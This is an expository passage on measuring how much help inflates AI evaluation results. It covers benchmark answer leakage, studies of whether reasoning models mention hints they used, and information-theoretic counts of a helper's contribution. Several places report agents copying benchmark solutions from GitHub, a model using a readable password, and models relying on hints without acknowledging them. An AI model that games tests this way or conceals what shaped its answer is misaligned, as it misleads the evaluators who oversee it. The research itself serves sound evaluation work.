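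Facts can settle a yes-or-no question without stating the answer. Suppose the question is whether Mozart could have owned a phonograph. The explanation "Mozart died in 1791, and Edison invented the phonograph in 1877" does not include the word "no", but the student only has to compare two dates. This would be fair help in a test of reasoning from facts, but it would count as leakage in a test of knowledge because it gives away most of the answer.

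The choice of which questions to explain made a larger difference. A small student model scored 58 percent on StrategyQA with its own explanations and 63 percent when a larger teacher model explained every question. The teacher then explained only the questions where it predicted its help would turn a wrong answer into a right one. When it used the correct answers to make these predictions, the student scored 71 percent with only 40 percent of the questions explained. The score reached 81 percent when the teacher was also given the student's actual confidence in the correct answer with and without help.

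Much of that last gain probably came from the answer key. If two independent attempts were right 58 and 63 percent of the time, at least one would be right 84 percent of the time, so anyone who knew the answers could get close to 81 percent by keeping the better attempt. When the teacher used only its own answers to choose which questions to help with, and helped with a fifth of them, the choice added about 2 points, compared with up to 7 points with the key. The teacher could also push the student's score down to chance by helping first on the questions where it predicted its explanations would be least useful.

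In one part of the study, the teacher could not leak the answers to the test questions, because it explained only a few practice questions and the student then answered new ones alone. The student's score rose from 55 to 61.6 percent with these explanations, and to 59 percent when the practice questions came with answers but no explanations, so the difference was small.

Models that tutor people have the same problem, since a tutor should help without solving the exercise. Jangra and Muresan warn that systems built on general-purpose models are likely to give answers away. They compared hints from 18 open models and found that more informative hints tended to reveal more of the answer. An evaluator who asks a general-purpose model to "help, but don't reveal the answer" should expect some leakage and check for it.

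People who receive help may not notice how little of the work they did. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 participants a learning task and a logic puzzle with one of four kinds of AI help. Those who used an ordinary assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least, while those who received guided hints learned the most. The participants were human, but the result is a reason to distrust any test-taker's account of how much help it needed.

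### Descriptions that come from the describer

Some researchers try to find out what a model has learned by feeding its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text, into a second model that describes them in words. An evaluator might hope to use these descriptions to show that the first model had a capability before it received any help. But the second model has knowledge of its own, so its descriptions can include information that the first model lacks.

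*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two such methods reveal information that can be found only by looking inside the model. The first test asked factual questions, such as what currency a country uses, and compared the two methods with a model that saw only the text the examined model had read. In the tests with Llama, the text-only model answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, the same as the better method, and the other method answered 38 percent correctly. A description could therefore do well on these questions without revealing anything about the inside of the model.

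They then invented people with invented countries, foods and hobbies, and trained only one of the two models on these facts. When only the model under study had learned them, both methods scored zero. When only the describing model had learned them, an accurate description should have scored about zero, because the other model knew nothing about these people. Instead, the method that had done better on the earlier questions gave the invented facts between 12 and 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing might explain the lowest scores but is less likely to explain the highest. The describing model seems to have reported what it had itself learned, much as the typed words named the facilitator's picture.

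These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for other methods or larger models. Still, it means that an evaluator who cites such a description as evidence of hidden knowledge should first show that the describing model lacks that knowledge.

### Answers already in the test

The test material can give away answers even when nobody is helping. In SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, a model gets a real report of a problem in a software project and has to change the code to fix it. The project's tests then check the change. Reports like these often include a suggested fix, because the programmers who wrote them were trying to help colleagues.

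In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 passing patches written by an agent built on GPT-4. In 82 cases, or 33 percent, the report or the comments below it gave the solution. One report from the mathematics project SymPy contained the exact code the model needed. After they removed these cases and others where weak tests had let a doubtful patch through, the agent's success rate fell from 12.47 to 3.97 percent. The lower figure is probably too low, because it counts every leaked task as a failure, and the agent might have solved some without the leak.

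A model may also have seen the answers in training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a hand-checked version of the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed the newer benchmark's 731 public tasks and judged that the instructions for 22 of them gave away details of the solution or the tests. One instruction told the agent which block of code to change, and in which function. The repaired version says only what error the program should report.

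The 23 engineers who reviewed the tasks followed the rule that the instruction must state any behaviour the hidden tests check, but not how the original programmers produced it. To check each repaired task, another engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, had to solve it from the new text. Leakage was still hard to judge. The engineers rejected 26 claims of leakage, more than for any other kind of defect.

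An agent with internet access can also look up the answer. In earlier runs of SWE-Bench Pro, one leading model copied the official solution word for word from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. So in about two-thirds of these cases, the model had copied a solution to a problem it could solve anyway, like GPT-5.3-Codex when it found a password that OpenAI had left readable. The other 114 successes may have depended on copying, though bad luck may explain some of the later failures. Blocking leaks does not always lower scores much. On the revised set of 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent without internet access.

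### Why a transcript does not settle the matter

One way to check whether a model relied on a leaked answer is to read its reasoning. Most leading models now reason in text before they answer, and a model that used the leaked answer might mention it in this chain of thought. Researchers test how often models do so by planting a hint and counting how often the model mentions it when the hint has changed its answer.

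Yanda Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Another early test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), marked the right answers to some solved examples with a black square and then put a square beside one option in the real question. When the square changed the answer, three reasoning models mentioned it between 17 and 35 percent of the time, while the best non-reasoning model did so 3 percent of the time.

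Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option, for example by crediting it to a Stanford professor. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across models. They acknowledged a supposed leak from the answer key 79 percent of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36 percent of the time.

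These figures may not show that models have become more open, though they look more reassuring than the 2025 results. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate rose from 39 to 75 percent between the two studies, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counted as acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second way of judging the same transcripts raised the overall figure from 70 to 83 percent. In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers, so an evaluator who sees only the final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements.

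In an assisted test, however, a leaked answer is usually correct. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) added correct answers to problems from AIME, the American mathematics contest, and tested two models that are now old. GPT-4o solved 17.5 percent of the problems unaided. When the prompt contained the answer, labelled as restricted data, it answered 70.8 percent correctly and mentioned the hint in 3 percent of its responses. So in roughly half of its responses, GPT-4o got the correct answer because of a hint it did not mention.

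The form of the hint made a large difference. When Gemini 2 Flash received the bare answer, supposedly from a professor, it was right 94 percent of the time and never mentioned the hint. When it received a sum that worked out to the answer, it was right 75 percent of the time and mentioned the hint in 78 percent of its responses. A model has to work out the sum, which shows up in its text, but it can use a bare answer without showing any work. The most complete leak may therefore be the hardest for evaluators to detect from the text. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

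Agents may leave even less evidence that they used a leaked answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 open-weight models that received information about a user's preferences, such as political views. All 15 were less likely to say they were tailoring their answer when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. They were also less likely to say so when they had to infer the preference from emails or notes than when they read a summary. This is only indirect evidence about leaks, since the study tested preferences rather than test answers, but an agent that finds a solution in a file also receives it through a tool.

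There is good reason not to read too much into a model's failure to mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought may omit a hint because it is incomplete, yet still reflect much of how the model reached its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, in which case no single step would reveal it. Zaman and Srivastava also found that repeated sampling produced mentions that were missing from a single transcript. With 16 samples, one small model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once.

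That figure is less reassuring for an evaluator who has only one transcript. A model with a 13 percent chance of mentioning a hint in one attempt has about an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Repeated sampling barely helped when the hint was hidden in the question's formatting, and two of the three models stayed below 50 percent even for the professor's suggestion. Whether or not the reasoning is faithful in Zaman and Srivastava's sense, an evaluator cannot conclude that no leak occurred because the model didn't mention one.

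Transcripts are more reliable as records of what an agent did. When Dan and colleagues left internet access open, the logs showed that Claude Opus 5 had contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the project it was supposed to fix in 25 of them. An agent has to run a command to fetch a solution, and the log records that command, but a model can read the answer in a helper's message without running one.

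## Counting the information a helper supplies

Transcripts may not show how much of a solution came from a helper, but an evaluator can put an upper limit on it by counting the helper's choices. If a helper sends the model only a few bits and the solution takes thousands of bits to specify, most of the solution must have come from the model. The count is easiest when the helper says nothing and only picks one of the model's attempts.

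Picking one of $N$ equally likely attempts supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts needs about 10 bits of selection. In practice the limit is a little higher, because 1,000 attempts have a 37 percent chance of containing no success. A 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts, and picking one of those supplies up to 11.6 bits.

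Picking one of 1,000 attempts supplies at most about ten bits, which may be a tiny part of a solution or all of it. Specifying a particular proof of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, takes about 15,600 bits. Many different proofs may be valid, which lowers the requirement, but nowhere near to ten bits, so someone who picks the one good proof out of 1,000 attempts has contributed very little of the proof. An AIME answer, however, is one of only 1,000 numbers and so contains at most ten bits. Someone who uses the answer key to pick one of 1,000 numerical answers may have supplied the whole answer.

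The same count applies to the helper who said only "too high" or "too low" about the remainder of $2^{1003}$. The six replies carried about one bit each, and an answer between 1 and 100 contains only 6.6 bits, so the replies supplied nearly all the information in the answer.

The selector's knowledge also matters. A program that runs an exploit and reports whether it worked can select as well as an expert, but an attacker could run the same program, so that kind of selection belongs in the budget of permitted help. Evaluators need to count only the bits that come from knowledge the eventual user won't have.

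### Charging for an expert's choices

Selecting among whole attempts is wasteful on long tasks, where one early mistake can spoil everything after it. For tasks that a model never completes alone, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed having an expert select at every step instead, a method called expert best-of-N. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests this method.

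Each time the agent has to act, it writes $N$ possible messages. A program ranks them by the probability that the model gives to each whole message. An expert reads down the list and takes the first message that seems likely to make progress. If that message is number $i$ on the list, the choice counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help.

The number of bits counted for a message comes from a probability fixed in advance, which is $1/(i(i+1))$ for the message at rank $i$. These probabilities run 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. Probabilities of $1/2^i$ would also add up to 1, but they fall much faster, so the sixteenth message would count as 16 bits instead of 8.1.

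To estimate the model's unaided success rate, the evaluator adds up the bits and calculates $2^{-\text{bits}}$. This is the same as multiplying the probabilities of the expert's choices $i_1, \dots, i_k$:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

Suppose an expert takes the first message at one step, the third at the next and the second at the last. These choices supply 1, 3.6 and 2.6 bits, or 7.2 in total. The estimated success rate is $1/2 \times 1/12 \times 1/6$, or 1 in 144, which is the chance that someone who knew nothing about the task, and picked ranks at random with these probabilities, would make the same three choices.

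### Why easy steps break the estimate

That reasoning fails when other choices would also have worked. Suppose a task has ten steps, each so easy that any message the model writes will do. The model always succeeds, but if the expert takes the first message at every step and each choice counts as one bit, the model's estimated chance of success is 1 in 1,024.

Højmark and colleagues argue that no other conversion from bits to success rates would fix this. Each trivial step tacked onto the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds a bit without much changing the success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, and no formula can turn the same number of bits into two different success rates.

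They trace the error to importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. The evaluator samples from a distribution $q$ that makes the event common, then multiplies each result by a weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under ordinary conditions. If half the model's messages at some step are useful and the expert takes only useful ones, each useful message becomes twice as likely as before, so the correct weight is 1/2. If nearly all the messages are useful, the correct weight is close to 1. Expert best-of-N never uses a weight above 1/2.

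The size of this error depends on how hard the step is. If a message's rank is unrelated to its usefulness, the average weight is 0.50 when every message is useful, 0.31 when half are, 0.083 when a tenth are and 0.0096 when a hundredth are. The formula's estimate is therefore nearly right for hard steps and half the correct size for trivial ones. The halving compounds across steps, so the estimate for a task with twenty trivial steps will be about a million times too low. The ranking can add another error, because long messages usually have a lower probability than short ones, so a useful step may rank late merely because it is detailed.

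To fix this, the expert could read all the messages at each step and use the share that would make progress as the weight. This takes more of the expert's time, and it assumes that an agent never recovers from a message the expert rejects.

### Starting from completed steps

Phuong and colleagues used expert help only where a cheaper procedure, the milestone method, had failed. It divides a task into stages and starts the model at each stage as if it had already completed the ones before. With $M_i$ standing for the completion of stage $i$, the estimate is

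$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i).$$

Giving a model several completed stages helps it a lot, but multiplying the success rates of the individual stages is meant to correct for that help. Suppose a task has three stages and the model gets through each one 10 percent of the time, so that it completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 100 times, they can expect about ten successes at each stage and can multiply the three rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task.

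Højmark and colleagues compared both methods with actual success rates on ten tasks, many of them adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, both now old models. They also ran each milestone 100 times and did three expert-guided runs per task, with 16 messages at each step. The table shows six of the tasks. A run counts as successful if its final answer was right.

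| Task | Actual success rate | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it, edit it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Work out who gave no gift in an exchange | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Run three scripts, each using the last result | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
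| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks and were only weakly related to the actual rates. The hardest task got a higher estimate than four of the easier ones. The doubling task has eight stages, and eight choices of the first message would give 1 in 256, or 0.4 percent, the estimate it received. Højmark and colleagues left failed expert runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates, so the true downward bias is, if anything, larger.

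Three runs per task is a small sample, and none of these tasks was as rare as the ones Phuong and colleagues had in mind. The formula is more accurate on hard steps, so it might also be more accurate on a task made up almost entirely of them. Real agent tasks are rarely like that, because agents also have to open files, read output and run commands between the difficult decisions.

The milestone method did much better. When a run counted as successful only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, nine of the ten actual success rates fell within the estimate's 97.5 percent confidence interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten were above the interval. Two of those seven were only slightly above it, which could easily be noise, but the gaps for the puzzle trail and the freon task were large.

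Agents can reach the right answer by a path that skips or reorders the milestones, and the method counts those paths as failures. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same in agents that use websites, which sometimes succeeded by valid routes that bypassed their intermediate goals. In a safety test, both biases make false negatives more likely.

Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can also overestimate a model's chance of completing the whole task. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, reports that agents which handle most individual steps correctly often fail the task as a whole. If an evaluator starts each stage from a solution written by a person, the model never has to build on its own flawed earlier work. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by starting from the model's own successful runs.

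They also suggested borrowing better methods from statistics, including weighted ensemble sampling, which came from physics simulations. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has since applied it to text. A program keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, each with a weight, and pauses at checkpoints to group them by how promising they look. It copies answers in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the weights to keep each group's total the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in the target event.

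This selection has a similar effect to the expert's, but the weights deduct that effect exactly, so the estimate is right on average whatever groups and checkpoints the evaluator chooses. A single run can still be far off. On a toxic story with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best settings were roughly twice as efficient as plain sampling, while random grouping gave an estimate of zero in 91 percent of runs. Liu and colleagues tested only toxic stories and harmful replies. With an agent, the program would also have to copy the state of the computer the agent was working on.

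### An answer that carries no information

Even with better sampling, it is unclear what the bits should measure. In Claude Shannon's information theory, which defines the bits counted so far, an outcome that is certain carries no information. The remainder of $2^{1003}$ on division by 101 is certain, because the question has only one answer. By this measure, a helper who tells the model "8" supplies zero bits, yet saves the model all the work. The earlier figure of 6.6 bits came from treating all the remainders as equally likely, as they seem to someone who hasn't done the arithmetic.

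*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know every consequence of a set of axioms as soon as it knew the axioms. Real mathematicians gain knowledge by deriving those consequences, without receiving anything from outside. Kolmogorov complexity has the same limitation. It measures the information in a text by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and a program a few characters long can calculate the remainder.

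What a helper saves the model is computation. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, make this point about tasks where a program can check the answer. A solver that never studied any mathematics could prove a theorem by going through every possible proof until one passed the check. Past data therefore gives such a solver no information in the classical sense, and its value lies in the time it saves. They cite a bound on how long a general-purpose search needs:

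$$T_U(x) \le 2^{\ell(A)}\, T_A(x).$$

Here $T_A(x)$ is the time that the best specialised method $A$ takes on problem $x$, $T_U(x)$ is the time the general search takes, and $\ell(A)$ is the length in bits of a description of $A$. Each bit of that description that the solver has in advance halves the bound.

Help in selecting among a model's attempts can be measured in bits in the same way. If a model would need 1,000 attempts on average, ten bits of help reduce that to one. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the help reduces the attempts needed. A 128-bit encryption key fits into 32 hexadecimal characters, but finding it by trial and error could take $2^{128}$ attempts, a 39-digit number.

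### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built the observer's limits into the definition. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods that an observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average surprise that any of those methods achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

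The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is how much seeing $X$ lowers that uncertainty, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$, where $\varnothing$ means seeing nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible method, this equals Shannon's measure.

The theory's example is an intercepted message in code. For an observer with unlimited computing power, the coded message contains all the information in the plain text. For a real reader, it contains almost no usable information until somebody decrypts it, so in this theory computation can create usable information. A worked-out answer supplies usable information in the same way a decrypted message does.

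An evaluator can apply the idea to a single model $M$, question $x$ and piece of help $h$ by comparing the probability of the right answer $y$ with and without the help:

$$u_M(h) = \log_2 \frac{p_M(y \mid x, h)}{p_M(y \mid x)}.$$

If a model is right once in 1,000 attempts and always right after a helper says "8", the helper supplied ten usable bits, the same number as for selection. If the model was already always right, the helper supplied none. Both results are sensible, but Shannon's measure could not have given the first.

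Usable information still does not distinguish revealing a capability from conferring one. Suppose an instruction about answer format raises a model's success rate from 2 to 90 percent, a gain of 5.5 usable bits. If naming a theorem produces the same rise, it also supplies 5.5 bits, although only the theorem contributes any mathematics. Usable information measures how much the help changed the model's performance, and one would expect removing a trivial obstacle to change it a lot.

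A related problem arises in scoring explanations. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula like the one above to measure how much an explanation helps a second model predict an answer. To avoid giving credit for repetition, it compares each explanation with a sentence that only combines the question and the answer, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

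Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested several such scores on StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier. Measured by plain usable information, the relevant facts that people had collected scored 0.121, while a sentence that only stated the answer scored 0.673. REV also rated the bare answer higher, at 0.147 compared with −0.038 for the facts. RORA, their own method, uses a small model to find the words that give the answer away, makes copies of the explanation with those words altered, and trains the scoring model to ignore the difference. With RORA, the facts scored 0.115, the facts followed by the answer scored 0.119, and the answer alone scored 0.038.

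So RORA's repair handles plain restatement, but it still gives full credit to facts that settle the question, such as "People can ride horses" when the question is whether a particular person could ride one. The evaluator has to decide whether such help is fair, since a fact that is acceptable help in a test of reasoning can be most of the solution in a test of knowledge.

METR's rule about general fixes is more useful here. If the evaluator writes an instruction before seeing the questions and adds it to all of them, it contains nothing specific to any one answer, however much it raises the score. But a hint chosen after the helper has read the solution can contain up to log2(N) bits about the answer, where N is the number of hints the helper could have chosen from.

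### One word and a long proof

A one-word hint is a hard case for any of these counts, because it is very short but may make the difference between failure and a proof several pages long. Suppose a helper picks one of 32 standard proof methods, which takes five bits, and the model then writes a valid proof half the time. If a program instead picked a method from the same list at random, the model would write a valid proof at least about 1.6 percent of the time. The evaluator could also try all 32 methods without knowing the solution. If a proof checker then finds a valid proof, the model wrote every line of it and has the capability relative to a budget of 32 general hints.

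The argument weakens as the list grows. If the word names an obscure lemma, one of 50,000 the helper might have chosen, it carries 15.6 bits. Picking at random would succeed about once in 100,000 attempts. Few people could run that many attempts at a task that takes an agent hours, so under a realistic budget the same kind of hint would have conferred the capability. The helper may also have spent months finding the right lemma.

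Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students, where contestants have to write full proofs. They had the model write a solution, look for errors in it and revise it, and they accepted a proof only after it had passed the model's own check five times. At first they gave hints for two problems, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry (working with coordinates) for Problem 2. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else, and got solutions to both.

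Huang and Yang conclude that the hints mainly reduced the model's searching rather than giving it a new capability. The proofs produced without hints are strong evidence for this, stronger than any count of bits. Induction and coordinates are also among the first methods a contestant would try, so each hint probably carried only a few bits. Huang and Yang report that working without the hints took more computation, but not how much more, so readers can't check whether the saving was as small as a few bits would suggest.

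## Measuring what a teaching phase adds

An evaluator can count the choices behind a hint because it is short, but a teaching phase may contain thousands of solved examples. Counting the bits in that text would reveal little about its effect, because most of it may repeat information the model already had. The useful measure is how much new information the model gains from the examples.

Donoway and colleagues propose measuring this in bits, based on the claim that unlocking a capability takes far less information than teaching one. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on English sentences and their translations without naming the language. If the translations are in French, which the model knows, the first pair or two will show it what the task is, and the rest will add very little. If they are in Kalamang, nearly every pair will contain words the model has never seen, so it will keep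 learning for as long as new words turn up. The model's first answers may be equally wrong in both cases, but it has to absorb much more information from the Kalamang pairs before its answers are right.

### From losses to bits

Each training example has an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, which is the right answer. Before the model trains on an example, it predicts the label. If it gives the right label a probability of $p$, its loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, the measure of information introduced in the first section. The loss is 2 bits when $p$ is 25 percent and 0.2 bits when $p$ is 87 percent.

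The model then trains on that example and moves on to the next. Let $\theta_{i-1}$ stand for its parameters after the first $i-1$ examples. Adding up the losses over all $n$ examples gives the minimum description length, or MDL:

$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Donoway and colleagues explain this sum with a story about two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the inputs and a copy of the same starting model, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob each label in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an expected label takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each label, both train their copies in the same way, so the copies stay identical. By the end, Bob has all the labels and the trained model, and the total number of bits Alice has sent him is the MDL.

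Some of those bits taught the model nothing general. Labels often have an unpredictable part, such as a choice between two equally good wordings, and even the trained model cannot foresee it. The trained model's average loss on new examples, $L_{\text{test}}$, estimates how large that part is. Subtracting it once for each label leaves the excess description length, or EDL:

$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n L_{\text{test}}.$$

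EDL adds up how much worse the model was at predicting each label than it was by the end of training. On a graph of loss against examples seen, it is the area between the falling curve and the final test loss. Training often goes through the same examples several times, but only the first pass counts towards MDL, so later passes affect EDL only by changing the final test loss.

A related theorem supports reading this area as information stored in the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) considers a similar sum, called regret, which compares the model during training with a fixed model on the same training labels. It proves that, apart from a correction term, regret is at least the size of a description of the trained parameters for someone who knows the training inputs and procedure.

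### Ten labels

Suppose two models train on the same ten labels. Both begin with a loss of 2 bits and end with a test loss of 0.2 bits. These are their losses on each label before they train on it:

| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Slow model | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 15.2 |

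Encoding ten labels at the final test loss would take 2 bits, so the fast model's EDL is 3.8 − 2 = 1.8 bits and the slow model's is 15.2 − 2 = 13.2 bits. Comparing performance before and after training would show no difference between the two models, but the slow model absorbed more than seven times as much information.

### What one label can teach

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified cases to show what EDL does and does not count. One case, in which the labels are random, shows that it counts neither effort nor rote memorisation. If each label is equally likely to be any of four options, encoding it takes 2 bits, and encoding ten takes 20. Encoding each new label with the trained model still takes 2 bits, so the model's EDL is 20 − 20 = 0. It may have memorised all ten training labels, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. If memorising them has made it overconfident, its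 test loss will rise above 2 bits and its EDL will be negative.

At the other extreme, a single example can be enough to identify the task. The right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", depending on the task. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to four readings of a task, and each predicts a different label. Encoding the first label takes 2 bits, and the label rules out three of the readings. If the model can already do what the remaining reading requires, it then gets every question right, and its EDL is only 2 bits. The fast model is in this situation. Similarly, a model inferred from two short biographies that it should state Marie Curie's nationality.

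Donoway and colleagues go further and argue that even a yes-or-no label can convey many bits about the rule behind the data. This is true only when the label is unlikely. If just one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes" for some input, a "yes" conveys 10 bits and identifies the rule. But the label will be "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024, so on average it conveys about a hundredth of a bit. In Shannon's theory, the average information a label conveys about a rule cannot exceed the label's entropy, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no label. A few examples can unlock a capability if the model has only a few interpretations left to choose between, or if each label is long enough to be informative.

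### Why the curve rises when a model has a lot to learn

Many skills consist of separate pieces, like the words of a language. Suppose a task involves $K$ equally common concepts, and the model masters each one as soon as it has seen an example of it, which lowers its loss on that concept by $\Delta$ bits. After $n$ random examples, it will have met about $K(1-e^{-n/K})$ concepts and paid $\Delta$ extra bits for each. A share $e^{-n/K}$ of new questions will still involve a concept it has not met, so the final model's excess loss on $n$ new examples is $n e^{-n/K}\Delta$. Subtracting this gives

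$$\text{EDL} \approx \Delta\left[K(1-e^{-n/K}) - n e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, the EDL per example is about 0.09 bits after 10 examples. It peaks at 0.6 bits after 179 examples ($1.79K$, where $K$ is the number of concepts), when the model has met about 83 percent of the concepts, and falls to 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. At first, what the model has learned helps with only a few test questions, so little of it counts as general. Each new concept then makes the model better at the whole test, until most examples repeat something it already knows.

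As the training set grows, EDL per example should fall throughout if training reveals a capability, because the first examples produce most of the effect. If training confers a capability, EDL per example should rise first and fall later.

The ten-label example produces both patterns. Assume that training stops after $n$ labels, that the test loss at that point equals the loss on the next label, and that both models stay at 0.2 bits after the tenth label.

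| Training labels | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, EDL per label | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Slow model, EDL per label | 0 | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 0.66 |

These patterns differ by degree. If the fast model had needed three labels to reach 0.2 bits, with its loss falling in equal steps, its EDL per label would have risen until the third label and then fallen. An evaluator whose smallest training set had ten labels would have missed the rise. So a capability the model gained by learning a few missing pieces would look like one it already had, unless the evaluator tested very small training sets.

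The format of the answers can also hide the rise. Suppose a model has to learn to write "The answer is 8" as well as to find remainders. It will learn the wording within a few examples, which produces an early burst of EDL. EDL per example then falls while the model still cannot find remainders, and rises only once that skill begins to develop. An evaluator who stopped during the fall might conclude that training was revealing an existing capability, when it had taught only the wording. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the label that contains the answer. Teaching the format beforehand, with clear instructions or a few examples in the prompt, also helps.

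### Evidence from fine-tuning experiments

In *Bits That Count*, Donoway and colleagues tested these predictions on Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Across models and tasks, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

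By themselves, the two patterns could just separate easy tasks from hard ones. The best evidence against that explanation comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew in advance. The researchers first taught a model a skill that the target task required, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information the target task took. The earlier lesson cut the requirement by a factor of about 10 to 100 and turned a teaching pattern into an elicitation pattern. The target task was the same, so its difficulty cannot explain the change. (Models with deliberately hidden abilities allow a similar check, because the researchers know the right verdict beforehand.)

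An independent study found a similar difference in learning speed. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model to match terms from a standard vocabulary of disease symptoms with their code numbers. Early in training, the model learned the terms it already had some latent knowledge of at a rate of 21.1 percent per pass through the data, compared with 9.7 percent for the others. It had stopped learning more terms from the first group by the tenth pass but was still learning the others at the twentieth. The result supports the idea behind EDL, though the study measured speed rather than bits.

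#### Bits per trained parameter

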